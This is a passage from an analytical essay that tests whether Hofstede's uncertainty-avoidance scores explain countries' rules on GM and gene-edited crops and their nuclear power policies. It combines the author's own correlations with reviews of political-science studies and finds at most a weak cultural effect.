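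Neither study reports a result for a culture score. The abstract of Vigani and Olper's 2012 paper lists "consumer risk aversion" among the important determinants, but no variable in the regression measures it. The journal version, *GMO standards, endogenous policy and the market for information* (2013), omits the phrase from its abstract and also allows for the tendency of neighbouring countries to have similar rules.

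Adding a culture score to the regression would not settle the question either. Uneasy consumers might buy more organic food and demand stricter environmental law, and the model already includes both factors. Controlling for them would hide any influence culture had through them. A simple correlation avoids that problem but leaves out everything else that affects the rules on GM crops.

### Comparing the index with uncertainty avoidance

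The following results come from a new calculation, not a published study. It combines the GM index with the UAI scores in Grand Valley State University's list of 30 countries. The GM index covers all of these countries except Iran, which leaves 29.

The correlation is 0.22, so the two measures share 5% of their variation. Its direction fits the cultural explanation, but chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in four. A straight line through the 29 points rises by only 0.14 between Singapore, which has the lowest UAI, and Greece, which has the highest. The GM rules of Spain and France differ by about as much, though the two countries have the same UAI.

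| Country | UAI | GM index |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 8 | 0.30 |
| Denmark | 23 | 0.75 |
| United States | 46 | 0.35 |
| Israel | 81 | 0.20 |
| Mexico | 82 | 0.35 |
| Chile | 86 | 0.35 |
| Argentina | 86 | 0.40 |
| Spain | 86 | 0.60 |
| France | 86 | 0.75 |
| Portugal | 104 | 0.75 |

Denmark has one of the lowest UAI scores on the list and rules as strict as Portugal's. Israel's UAI is 58 points higher than Denmark's, and its rules are the loosest of the 29 countries. The four countries with a UAI of 86 have scores across most of the GM index's range.

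EU membership alone accounts for about 67% of the variation, and adding the UAI raises that to 68%. The 11 countries that were then members average 0.68 on the GM index, and the other 18 average 0.40. The UAI does not explain this difference, because the members' average UAI is 69 and the other countries' is 62. On the fitted straight line, that small gap corresponds to a difference of only 0.01 in the GM index, whereas the actual difference is 0.28.

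The 67% means that the 11 countries are far from being 11 separate tests of culture. It does not prove that EU institutions caused the strictness, because EU members are also mostly rich, they import a lot of animal feed, and their governments agreed to the common law in the first place.

Among those 11 countries, the correlation between the UAI and the GM index is −0.04. This is weak evidence against the cultural explanation, because members' rules could differ on little except coexistence. The other 18 countries were free to write their own rules, and there the correlation is 0.31, which means the UAI accounts for 10% of the variation in the index. This result is the most favourable to the cultural explanation, but it depends heavily on Japan, which has a UAI of 92 and an index of 0.70. Without Japan, the correlation falls to 0.17.

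The overall correlation is just as sensitive to the choice of countries. Turkey and Switzerland are missing from the list of 30, but other listings give them UAI scores of 85 and 58. Adding them lowers the correlation from 0.22 to 0.15, because Turkey's GM rules scored only 0.15. Russia, with a UAI of 95, scored 0.45 in 2008, but by 2023 it had a complete ban on GM crops, according to *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants*. Updating Russia's score to the maximum of 1.00 and leaving every other country at its 2008 score raises the correlation to 0.31, which is still not statistically significant.

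A sample of 29 countries is too small to rule out a modest cultural effect. The data are compatible with any true correlation between about −0.16 and 0.54. A correlation of 0.22 would need around 80 countries to be statistically significant. Confirming the correlation of 0.13 expected from a chain of three moderately strong steps would take more than 200 independent countries, which is more than exist. The data do, however, exclude the strong claim that a country's UAI largely determines its GM rules.

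Planting data provide a check on written law, and they do not favour the cultural explanation. According to Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*, farmers in Brazil and Argentina had 91.7 million hectares of GM crops in 2024, and farmers in the United States and Canada had 87.1 million. Brazil's UAI is 76 and Argentina's is 86, compared with 46 for the United States and 48 for Canada. *Cultivating awareness*, an article about plant disease and botanical gardens, names Spain and Portugal, which both have high UAI scores, as the only EU countries that grow GM crops. The article treats worldwide differences in adoption as partly cultural but does not compare them with any measure of culture.

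Researchers have proposed this comparison more often than they have made it. In *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018) list Hofstede's model as one of eight possible explanations and leave the testing to later work. They use *masculinity*, Hofstede's score for competitiveness and sharply divided roles for men and women, as their example rather than uncertainty avoidance. They expect countries that score high on masculinity to be slower to take precautions. Among the same 29 countries, masculinity correlates with the GM index at −0.16, which is in the expected direction but no more convincing than the result for the UAI.

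### Newer rules for gene-edited crops

Recent country comparisons mostly concern *gene editing*, which changes a plant's DNA at a chosen point and need not leave foreign DNA behind. The Genetic Literacy Project, an American advocacy group, rates countries' rules for the simplest edits, such as deleting a very small piece of DNA. It developed its numerical index with another advocacy group, according to Consumer Choice Center's *GLP Releases Global Gene Editing Regulation Tracker and Index*. The tracker behind the ratings has not been updated since 2024, according to *I've made new tool to help track & communicate crop GE regulatory change* (2026), which introduces a set of maps to replace it. The ratings are therefore no longer a safe basis for a new test.

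A survey by Ricroch, Ben Rahal and Genty covers the 196 countries it counts as members of the United Nations, with the four parts of the United Kingdom listed separately. It found that 24 allowed gene-edited plants for any use, 37 were discussing legislation, seven regulated them like older GM plants and three prohibited them. Another 114 had no legislation, which makes a worldwide correlation with culture hard to interpret because a missing law may reflect either tolerance or more urgent government priorities. Countries that had authorised older GM plants were 22.6% more likely to approve edited ones. Past policy therefore predicts new policy to some extent, but a stable farm lobby would explain that pattern as easily as a stable culture.

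Countries known to be lenient towards edited plants have a higher average UAI score than the full list of 30 countries. *Molecular Targets and Trait Innovation in CRISPR-Edited Vegetable Crops* names the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Argentina, Brazil and Israel as countries that treat edited plants without foreign DNA like conventional ones, and *From Lab to Field* adds several more, including Chile and Colombia. The nine countries named here average 72, compared with 64.5 for the full list. *Market introduction of plant varieties and products with gene-edited traits* singles out Russia and Mexico as strict, and they score higher still, at 95 and 82. Two strict countries are too few to establish a pattern, but the nine lenient ones make it hard to argue that an uncertainty-averse public keeps a new crop technology out.

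Japan is the clearest case because its rules for older GM products were among the strictest in the 2008 index. In 2019 it stopped requiring labels on edited organisms without foreign DNA, and it has since approved four edited food crops, according to *Genome editing beyond transgenes*. Only one of these, a tomato, has reached consumers. It is sold only online, and some consumers want mandatory labels. Edited plants may seem more familiar than plants with genes from other species, but if culture explained the rules, countries less averse to uncertainty should still have accepted them sooner. Denmark and Sweden, with UAI scores of 23 and 29, must wait for the EU's more lenient rules on edited plants. These will take effect in mid-2028, nine years after Japan changed its own, according to Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations*.

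## Genetically modified food: why Europe and North America parted

Wohlers (2010), in *Regulating Genetically Modified Food*, makes the most direct argument that culture helps to explain why Europe and North America regulate GM food so differently. He followed policy in the United States, Canada and the EU from 1990 to 2006, and later extended the comparison to Brazil. Comparing policy over time can show how governments arrived at their rules, whereas the sixty-country index records each country's rules at a single date.

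### Wohlers's case for culture

As background, Wohlers uses the UAI scores of the United States (46), Canada (48) and the EU (78). Wohlers then examines how the public and the regulators saw GM food, using a scheme devised by the American scholar Howard Margolis that sorts people by whether they see danger, opportunity, both or neither.

| Attitude | Sees danger | Sees opportunity | Likely response |
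|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | yes | yes | weigh one against the other |
| Cautious | yes | no | better safe than sorry |
| Opportunistic | no | yes | go ahead |
| Indifferent | no | no | ignore the subject |

He used opinion polls to classify the public, and policy statements, reports and regulations to classify officials. He expected strict new laws where people tolerate little uncertainty and are cautious, and small changes to existing laws where they tolerate more and are opportunistic or indifferent. He expected inconsistent policy where caution and opportunism are equally strong, however much uncertainty people tolerate.

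The North American and European cases seem to fit. Around 70% of Americans supported biotechnology in the 1990s, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided in 1992 that existing food law could cover GM products. European officials stressed the dangers and wrote separate laws. Wohlers makes the fairly modest claim that culture adds something to the usual explanations, but three parts of the argument are weak.

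The first is the EU's score of 78, which is the average for Germany, France, Italy and Spain, the countries he treats as dominant. It leaves out Denmark (23), Sweden (29) and the United Kingdom (35), although the UK then had as many votes as Germany, France or Italy in the Council, where member governments vote on EU law. The average for all 15 countries that were members before 2004 is 66, which is 20 points above the American score instead of 32, and the members' scores span 89 points. Danes and Swedes were among the Europeans least supportive of GM food, and they also did unusually well on a quiz about biotechnology, so neither a high UAI nor ignorance explains their opposition.

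The evidence about officials' attitudes is also partly circular, because the FDA was justifying its own lenient rules when it said that GM food was safe and useful. Polls are better evidence because they are independent of the regulators, but they match policy less closely. From 2001 onwards only about a quarter of Americans said they supported GM food, yet in 2003 the FDA dropped a plan to make companies notify it before selling a new GM product.

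### Brazil's change of course

The third weakness is Brazil. Its UAI of 76 is almost the same as the EU figure of 78, so the index predicts strict law. The extended comparison matches this score where it describes Brazil as similar to the Europeans, who are less tolerant of uncertainty, but contradicts it where it describes Brazil as more tolerant than the United States and Canada.

Brazilian law began strict and became permissive. In 1998 the federal biosafety commission voted 13 to 1 to allow Monsanto's weedkiller-resistant soya. A consumer organisation sued, joined by Greenpeace, and in 2000 a federal court ruled that the crop needed an environmental impact study first. The ruling effectively kept GM soya illegal until 2003.

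Farmers in the southern Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul planted GM soya anyway, with seed smuggled from Argentina. By one estimate, GM varieties rose from 15% of the state's soya in 1999 to 80% in 2004. The state government had declared the state GM-free, partly in the hope of selling conventional soya to Europe. By 2003 more than a tenth of the national harvest was GM. President Lula's government, which had just launched a campaign against hunger, could hardly destroy the crop, so it legalised its sale, at first temporarily. A 2005 law gave the biosafety commission the final say on whether a GM crop was safe to sell, and by July 2011 the commission had approved 31 GM products.

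In national polls between 2001 and 2003, more than 70% of Brazilians opposed planting GM crops, and nearly two-thirds thought GM food could threaten health. Brazil therefore had most of what the cultural explanation requires, including a high UAI score, a sense of danger and a demand for restriction. Restrictive regulation did not follow, because farmers who had already planted the crop had more influence than the public opposed to it. Classifying Brazil as a case of "inconsistent policy" would not show that the index predicts regulation, because that category applies at any UAI score.

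### The change in Europe during the 1990s

The political scientist David Vogel argues in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) that before about 1990 the United States was often stricter than Europe. A 1958 American law banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, however small the dose. American regulators withheld approval from thalidomide, a sedative that harmed thousands of babies in Europe. Most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, but the European Community did not effectively require them until the early 1990s.

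Vogel attributes much of the later reversal to European scandals that destroyed trust in regulators. The worst food scandal was BSE, or mad cow disease. In March 1996 British ministers, who had long assured the public that beef was safe, announced that the disease had probably killed people. The first large shipments of American GM soya reached Europe that autumn. Before the crisis, European opinion of GM food was mildly favourable, with average support in surveys of +0.47 in 1991 and +0.40 in 1993 on a scale from −2 to +2.

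A fixed country score cannot by itself explain why the stricter side changed around 1990. Trust in regulators also explains how Americans and the British reacted to food scares better than the UAI does. When a GM maize not approved for human consumption turned up in American taco shells in 2000, companies recalled the products, shoppers did not panic and the FDA kept its policy. A defender of the cultural account could attribute this calmer reaction to Americans' uncertainty avoidance, but the British, whose UAI is 11 points lower, turned sharply against GM food after BSE.

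Food scares cannot fully explain the split either. The EU had passed a separate law on releasing GM organisms in 1990, and a report to the European Parliament had called for a moratorium as early as 1987. BSE helps to explain why approvals stopped in the late 1990s, but not why Europe had already chosen a separate and stricter system.

The general reversal may also be smaller than Vogel's examples suggest. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005), Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues listed almost 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random and compared how strictly each side had regulated them from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant average difference over the whole period, and only a modest shift towards greater European strictness after about 1990. This is also a problem for the cultural account, because if Europeans' dislike of uncertainty made their law stricter, the effect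 should appear across many risks, not only in famous disputes such as GM food.

### Supermarkets, campaigners and farmers

In *Genes, Trade, and Regulation* (2003), Thomas Bernauer, a political scientist at ETH Zurich, explains how public distrust turned into law. His explanation depends on which groups could organise and which stayed united.

European campaigners could pressure a small number of supermarket chains. A chain gained little from cheaper GM ingredients and risked losing customers to competitors if it sold them. Once the chains removed GM ingredients from their own brands, food manufacturers had to follow, and biotechnology companies lost important allies. In the United States, farmers, seed companies and food manufacturers mostly stayed on the same side, and campaigners found it harder to rouse consumers.

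Britain shows that this process did not depend much on a high UAI. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and the country's largest supermarkets soon did the same. Culture could still play a part in Bernauer's account, which relies on European shoppers having been easier to alarm. Two possible reasons for this are distrust after BSE and ideas about food and farming.

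### EU rules and the trade dispute

EU procedure made it easier for national governments to be strict than to be lenient. Under the 1990 law, a company applied to one national authority for approval to sell a crop across the Community. If other governments objected, member governments voted on a decision drafted by the European Commission, the EU's executive. After approval, a government could still ban the crop on its own territory by claiming new evidence of danger, but no government could allow commercial planting of a crop that the EU had not approved.

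Bernauer argues that bans by individual countries push common European standards upwards, because they disrupt the common market and the Commission then has to offer stricter common rules to bring those countries back. In the United States, the federal government can stop this process. Vermont passed its own GM labelling law in 2014, but Congress overrode it in 2016 with a national disclosure rule that became compulsory in 2022.

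EU governments' positions on GM crops in the 1990s are hard to reconcile with fixed national attitudes. In 1996 France was the only member to vote for a GM maize whose application it had sponsored. Three years later it joined Denmark, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg in declaring that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability. Seven others signed a statement calling for a more precautionary approach. Only Ireland, the United Kingdom and Portugal signed neither statement, though Portugal has the second-highest uncertainty avoidance index (UAI) score in the EU. The Commission could legally approve crops without majority support but chose not to confront so many governments, and approvals stopped from 1998 to 2004.

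The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had delayed approvals without justification and that bans in six member countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe. The three complainants shared an interest in exporting GM crops. Argentina has the same Uncertainty Avoidance Index (UAI) score as France, one of the countries whose bans it challenged.

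### Accounts of culture without a score

Culture in a broader sense could still matter despite the failures of the UAI. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and law, compared biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain and Germany in *Designs on Nature* (2005). She uses the term *civic epistemology* for the established ways a country's public tests claims to knowledge before government acts on them.

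In her account, Americans test a claim by having rival experts challenge one another openly, often in court, and officials defend decisions with measurements. The British rely more on people with a record of public service and on evidence that ordinary citizens can recognise. Germans place more trust in committees in which experts and representatives of different groups reach an agreed position.

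These habits led American agencies to ask whether the final *product* was dangerous, which suited the principle of substantial equivalence. British regulators treated genetic modification as a new *process* that experts should watch case by case. This approach depended on trust in official advisers, which BSE had badly damaged. Jasanoff can therefore explain why Britain and the United States regulated GM food differently, even though their UAI scores are close and Britain's lower score would predict less caution there.

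In *Cultural Politics and the Transatlantic Divide over GMOs* (2015), Hannes Stephan, a political scientist at the University of Stirling, examines what people value about food and land. Many Europeans see farmland as part of nature and regional heritage, while Americans more often associate nature with wilderness and see large farms as places of production. A GM field can therefore seem like an intrusion on nature in Bavaria but normal agriculture in Iowa. European opponents also presented GM crops as a form of American industrial farming, so rejecting them became a way to defend a national or European identity. Stephan thinks such ideas lead to laws only when campaigners and politicians draw on them.

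Unlike a single score, this kind of culture concerns a particular subject. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024) cites human insulin made by genetically modified microorganisms as a well-known product of the technology. Europeans have been far more willing to accept such medical uses than GM food. A country's UAI is the same for both, but ideas about food and landscape apply only to GM food. The benefit to patients may also explain the difference, so the contrast does not prove Stephan right, but it is evidence against a general dislike of the unknown as the explanation.

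The richer accounts are harder to test. Jasanoff and Stephan drew their explanations from the same countries they were trying to explain, and neither offers a measure that someone could apply to Brazil or Japan before looking at its laws. Once a policy is known, it is easy to find a national habit that fits it. These accounts are most convincing as explanations of how a decision came about and much less useful for predicting the next one.

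### The EU's 2026 reform for gene-edited plants

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that its GM law also covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods. The Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and governments argued over them for almost three years. The new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. It covers *new genomic techniques*, which means editing a plant's own DNA and adding genes from plants that could breed with it.

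The regulation creates two classes, described in the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) and in the statements of member governments:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | few changes, of kinds that conventional breeding could produce | larger or more complex changes |
| Before sale | check that the plant qualifies | risk assessment and authorisation |
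| Labels | seed and other planting material only | existing GM rules |
| National bans on growing | no | yes |

Plants edited to survive weedkiller or to produce an insecticide cannot enter category 1. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Companies can patent the plants, with some safeguards for farmers and small breeders.

In the decisive Council vote on 21 April 2026, Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against the law, while Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026). The other 18 countries voted in favour. They represented 66.59% of the EU's population, according to Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NTGs*, and the law needed 65%. Greece and Portugal, which have the highest UAI scores in the EU, both voted in favour. Each has more than 2% of the EU's population, so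 either could have stopped the reform by abstaining.

The table below, a new calculation, compares this vote with two earlier occasions when member countries could choose how strict to be. In 2015 the EU let governments ban the growing of GM crops without having to give a scientific reason, and 17 did so for their whole territory. The scores come from *Uncertainty Avoidance*, except those for Croatia (80) and Slovenia (88), which come from a textbook table published by McGraw-Hill. Neither source includes Cyprus or Latvia, so the averages exclude them.

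| Stricter choice | Countries making it | Their average UAI | Average UAI of the rest | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a ban on an approved GM crop, challenged at the WTO in 2003 | 6 of 15 | 80 | 58 | 0.41 |
| Opted out of growing GM crops, 2015 | 17 of 28 | 76 | 65 | 0.24 |
| Opposed the gene-editing reform or abstained, 2026 | 9 of 27 | 78 | 70 | 0.18 |

All three correlations are in the direction the cultural account predicts, but none is statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero about one time in eight for the first choice, one in four for the second and four in ten for the third. The three tests are also not independent, because Austria and Germany were on the stricter side every time. A small cultural effect within Europe remains possible, and the 2003 bans are the best evidence for it in this dispute.

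Positions have also moved since 2015. Of the 17 countries that opted out that year, 11 voted for the 2026 reform, including France, Italy, Greece and Poland. This shift is consistent with a dislike of uncertainty, because edited plants are more familiar, but that does not explain why Austria and Hungary, with UAI scores of 70 and 82, did not support the reform when Greece, with 112, did.

Five of the six countries that voted against the regulation explained their votes in statements attached to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques* (2026). Four appealed to the precautionary principle, and Slovenia mentioned possible unintended genetic changes, so uncertainty was part of the argument. Slovakia, whose UAI is only 51, objected mainly to the lack of labels for consumers. Croatia and Hungary wanted each country to be able to ban the plants.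 Austria, where organic growers farm about a quarter of the agricultural land, warned that keeping unlabelled edited plants out of organic produce would be expensive and that patents could drive small breeding companies out of the market.

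## Nuclear power: countries that built, stopped and changed course

Dislike of uncertainty could turn a country against nuclear power or lead it to build more reactors. Nobody can predict when the next serious accident will happen, radiation is invisible, and the cancers it causes may take decades to appear, so a society that feels threatened by the unknown might want its reactors closed. But if that society runs on imported oil and gas, it also depends on foreign governments and unpredictable prices. It might then see reactors as protection, because a reactor can run for a year or more on one load of fuel.

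Hofstede's theory does not predict whether worry about accidents or about energy supply will have more influence on policy. If researchers can choose between the two after looking at a country's policy, any policy will confirm the theory, so it helps to fix two predictions in advance. The *accident prediction* is that high-UAI countries reject nuclear power and low-UAI countries accept it. The *supply prediction* is the reverse, that high-UAI countries build reactors and low-UAI countries do without them.

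Both predictions fit the timing poorly. If unfamiliarity drives strict regulation, governments should have been strictest in the 1950s and 1960s, when engineers had the least experience of reactors. Most Western governments promoted reactors then, and the bans and phase-outs came later. The accidents at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) could plausibly have increased uncertainty, even as experience grew, by revealing dangers that the public had not considered. But in that case the accidents caused the change, and the scores measure at most how strongly each country reacted.

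### What predicts public support

A search found no studies that use the UAI to predict countries' nuclear policies. The closest test of an energy technology concerns wind power. In *Aligning Wind Energy Development with National Cultural Dimensions*, Allison (2019) used the World Values Survey to build a new score for tolerance of uncertainty. Among 42 countries, those more tolerant of uncertainty tended to have more wind capacity. Allison suggests that these countries are less concerned about wind's variable output. By the same reasoning, countries less tolerant of uncertainty should prefer steady sources such as nuclear power, but Allison did not test that.

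Researchers have studied public support for nuclear power much more closely. Wang and Kim (2018), in *Comparative Analysis of Public Attitudes toward Nuclear Power Energy*, used a 2009 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll, with about 1,000 interviews in each of 27 countries. Respondents said whether the share of nuclear power in the energy supply should fall, stay the same or rise. Overall, 34% wanted less, 45% no change and 20% more.

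The best predictor of a person's answer was trust that the industry and its regulators could run reactors safely, closely followed by belief in the benefits of nuclear power, and then by fear for oneself and one's family. These perceptions, together with how well informed people felt, accounted for 29% of the variation between individuals, while age, sex, education, social class and having lived near a reactor accounted for less than 3%. Three national features also mattered: how much nuclear power a country already had, how environmentalist its people were and where they stood politically. None of the 11 country measures was a Hofstede or GLOBE score.

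Fear of nuclear power alone is a poor predictor of public support for it. Wang and Kim cite research by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues in which the French and American publics both regarded nuclear power as a serious risk. The French were slightly more supportive because they saw a greater economic benefit and trusted experts and government more.

Opinion research gives the supply prediction mixed support. *The outlooks of nuclear energy in society*, a review of 82 articles, concludes that people who worry about energy security are generally more favourable to nuclear power. However, Jäckle and Bauschke (2012), in *Comparing socialization, cultural and individual level effects on attitudes towards nuclear energy*, found that neither a country's actual dependence on foreign energy nor its electricity price predicted attitudes across 27 countries, while green parties and familiarity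 with nuclear power did. Both findings can hold if people's worries about supply have little to do with how much energy their country imports.

EU countries that relied heavily on nuclear power had less public opposition to it, but only slightly more support for expanding it. *Structural Dependence and Attitudinal Divergence* (Song, Kim and Koo, 2026) identifies ten EU countries that got over 30% of their electricity from nuclear power in 2009. In Wang and Kim's figures, an average of 25% of people in those ten countries wanted less nuclear power, compared with 41% in the other 17. The shares who wanted more were almost the same, at 22% and 19%. People may get used to reactors, or governments may have built them where fewer people objected.

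The results of the same survey can be compared directly with the UAI. This comparison is a new calculation rather than a published result, and it excludes Cyprus and Latvia, as the earlier comparison of EU votes did.

| Countries | Number | Correlation between UAI and wanting more nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| All with a UAI score | 25 | −0.32 |
| EU members before 2004 | 15 | −0.73 |
| Newer members | 10 | 0.13 |

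Chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong as the one for the 15 older members only about twice in a thousand tries, and its direction fits the accident prediction. At one end are Greece and Portugal, where fewer than 10% wanted more nuclear power, and at the other are Sweden and the United Kingdom, where almost 30% did. The result is somewhat less convincing than that probability suggests, because it comes from one of several possible ways to divide the countries and because northern and southern Europe differ in much besides uncertainty avoidance. The correlation with wanting *less* nuclear power is also weaker, at 0.48. Even so, this is better evidence for a link between the UAI and attitudes to a technology than anything in the data on genetically modified crops.

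The link did not extend to policy. Of the 25 countries in the full set, the 15 with working reactors in 2009 had an average UAI of 69, and the ten without had an average of 74. The correlation between having reactors and UAI was −0.09.

How people handle difficult choices does not seem to explain their views on nuclear power either. In *Nuclear Attitudes after Chernobyl*, Eiser, Hannover and colleagues (1990) surveyed 840 people at universities in Australia, England, France, West Germany and the Netherlands in the month after the accident. Decision-making style, such as a habit of avoiding hard decisions, was largely unrelated to these views, but more conservative respondents tended to be more supportive of nuclear power. People at universities do not represent the general population, and decision-making style is only a rough measure of dislike of uncertainty.

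### Seven countries compared

People most often contrast France with Germany. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government and the state utility EDF began building reactors in large numbers. *Climate concerned but anti-nuclear* (Sonnberger, Ruddat and colleagues, 2021) reports that these supplied 78% of the country's electricity by 2015. That year the government decided to cut the share to 50% by 2025, but parliament postponed the target and then dropped it in 2023.

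Germany changed its nuclear policy three times in less than a decade. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a phase-out law in 2002, and a conservative-liberal government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. After Fukushima, the same government closed eight of the 17 reactors and set an end date of 2022 for the rest. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last closures until April 2023.

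Austria and Denmark are at opposite ends of the UAI, but both rejected nuclear power. Austria had finished a reactor at Zwentendorf when voters rejected it in a referendum in November 1978, by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. A swing of half a percentage point would have opened the plant without any change in Austria's culture. Parliament then banned nuclear electricity. Denmark never started building a nuclear plant, and its parliament removed nuclear power from energy planning in 1985.

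Both countries had less to give up than France or Germany. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb studied anti-nuclear movements in 18 rich democracies and argued that preventing a first reactor is easier than closing existing ones, because less money and fewer powerful interests are at stake. In Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, protests began while nuclear power was still being planned.

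Japan and South Korea have similar UAI scores, import nearly all their fuel and built large nuclear programmes. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident and ran none between September 2013 and August 2015. It has restarted some under stricter safety rules, and in 2025 the government dropped its aim of relying less on nuclear power. South Korea had no such accident, but President Moon Jae-in announced a phase-out in 2017. He asked a panel of 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built reactors, and 59.5% said yes. His successor abandoned the phase-out in 2022.

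In Sweden's 1980 referendum, often described as a vote against nuclear power, all three options involved an eventual phase-out. The two that allowed the country to finish and use 12 reactors first won a combined 58% of the vote. Parliament set 2010 as the end date. In June 2010, with ten reactors still running, it voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones.

| Country | UAI | Position in early 2026 | Prediction it fits |
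|---|---|---|---|
| France | 86 | 57 reactors, six more planned | supply |
| Germany | 65 | no reactors; new government had not reversed the exit | neither |
| Austria | 70 | constitutional ban | accident |
| Denmark | 23 | no reactors; government studying newer designs | supply |
| Japan | 92 | restarting reactors; aims for 20% of electricity in 2040 | supply |
| South Korea | 85 | building reactors, with two further large ones planned | supply |
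| Sweden | 29 | six reactors; state aid available for new ones | accident |

In the table, a score is high if it is above the 30-country average of 64.5. Germany's score is too close to that average to support either prediction. Of the other six countries, four fit the supply prediction and two fit the accident prediction, a split that could easily occur by chance.

The tally also depends on the year, although the UAI scores were the same throughout. It would have been five to one in favour of the supply prediction at the end of 1985, when Sweden was committed to a phase-out, and three to three in 2018, when South Korea was committed to a phase-out.

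### Kitschelt's account of protest and the state

The German political scientist Herbert Kitschelt offered the best-known institutional explanation for why similar protests had such different results. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compares France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany on two features of the state. The first is how open it is to new demands, which depends on such things as the number of parties, the independence of the legislature and outside groups' access to ministers. The second is how well the government can carry out a policy it has chosen. Central control and influence over industry make this easier, while independent courts and powerful regions make it harder.

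| | Government can carry out its policy | Government struggles to do so |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to new demands** | Sweden | United States |
| **Closed to new demands** | France | West Germany |

According to this explanation, opponents of nuclear power use official routes such as parties, hearings and petitions where the state is open, and they have some chance of being heard. Where it is closed, they are more likely to occupy building sites and clash with the police. The state's capacity then determines whether opposition can stop reactors that the government still wants. If courts and regions can obstruct officials who remain unpersuaded, the reactors are delayed. A large movement that the existing parties ignore has a reason to form its own party.

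The French government could ignore opponents of nuclear power and keep building. The West German government also ignored its opponents, but they managed to delay construction, and the conflict helped create the Greens. In the United States, hearings, lawsuits and changing safety requirements slowed projects and raised their costs without a national ban. In Sweden, the established parties took up the issue, called a referendum and adopted a phase-out that the state could carry out.

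Public support alone does not explain France's acceptance of nuclear power. According to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*, protest was as widespread in France as elsewhere, but opponents in Germany, Switzerland and Sweden had official channels through which they could delay construction. *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, a four-country comparison, found considerable anti-nuclear litigation in the 1970s in France, West Germany and the United States. Court cases mostly delayed projects. When Kitschelt was writing, no appeal court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a licence to build or operate a reactor.

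Four countries are too few to separate this explanation from a cultural one. The two open states in Kitschelt's scheme, Sweden and the United States, have lower UAI scores than the two closed ones, France and Germany, so a cultural theorist could argue that people who dislike uncertainty create closed states. That argument would not explain the difference between France and Germany.

Kolb extended the comparison to 18 countries and measured how far each had fallen short of its planned nuclear capacity before Chernobyl. His index of openness covered federalism, referendums, judicial review, the number of parties, a second parliamentary chamber and the relationship between government and legislature. Institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, conflict among political and business leaders, and whether the anti-nuclear movement was trying to prevent a programme or end one. Kolb criticised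 earlier researchers for exaggerating the role of institutions by leaving out public opinion and conflict among leaders. His findings suggest that culture may still affect policy through public opinion, if that opinion depends on more than current politics.

The reaction to Chernobyl suggests that politics shapes much of the public response to nuclear accidents. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, counted newspaper reports of protests in four countries between 1975 and 1989. After the accident, protest surged in West Germany, rose moderately in Switzerland, barely rose in France and did not change in the Netherlands. If a higher UAI predicted more alarm after an accident, France would have been the most alarmed, since its score of 86 is the highest of the four. Officials also responded differently. In Kehl, on the German bank of the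 Rhine, they told children to stay off the grass, while officials across the bridge in Strasbourg declared lettuce safe to eat.

Koopmans and Duyvendak concluded that political circumstances, rather than a German tendency to hysteria, explained why the Chernobyl accident led to more protest in West Germany than in France or the Netherlands. Less than a month before the accident, a campaign against a nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria had drawn 80,000 demonstrators, and the Social Democrats already opposed the plant. The French anti-nuclear movement had shrunk after the Socialists took office in 1981, and every major party still supported nuclear power. The Dutch government postponed a decision on new reactors just before an election, which removed the obvious target for protest.

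Germany and Switzerland received higher average doses of radiation than France and the Netherlands, although local levels varied enormously and nobody could assess them reliably in the first weeks. The stronger argument is that policy may have caused some of the national difference in fear. Koopmans and Duyvendak found that anti-nuclear movements changed public opinion most where they had managed to block or slow construction. If so, fear will look like the cause in a survey taken after the policy.

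### Parties, referendums, utilities and fuel

Green parties got nuclear phase-outs passed into law in Germany in 2002 and in Belgium in 2003, when they were partners in national governments. Belgium has a UAI of 94, but the Greens' entry into government explains its phase-out law without reference to that score. Greens can also influence policy from outside government. They were in opposition nationally when Germany chose its faster exit in 2011, but they had just won enough votes to lead the state government of Baden-Württemberg, a conservative stronghold with several reactors.

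Referendums can override parties that favour nuclear power, as in Austria. In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident, Italian voters blocked a government plan for new reactors. Swiss voters confirmed a gradual phase-out in 2017. French voters had no comparable power. The Socialist government of the early 1980s allowed local consultations on reactors, but regional bodies could overrule them, and Kitschelt notes that unwilling regions faced threats of economic hardship.

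State ownership helped France and South Korea build reactors, because a public utility can borrow cheaply and order a series of similar ones. Sweden's largest nuclear operator is also state-owned but had to plan for a phase-out, so state ownership does not guarantee a nuclear programme.

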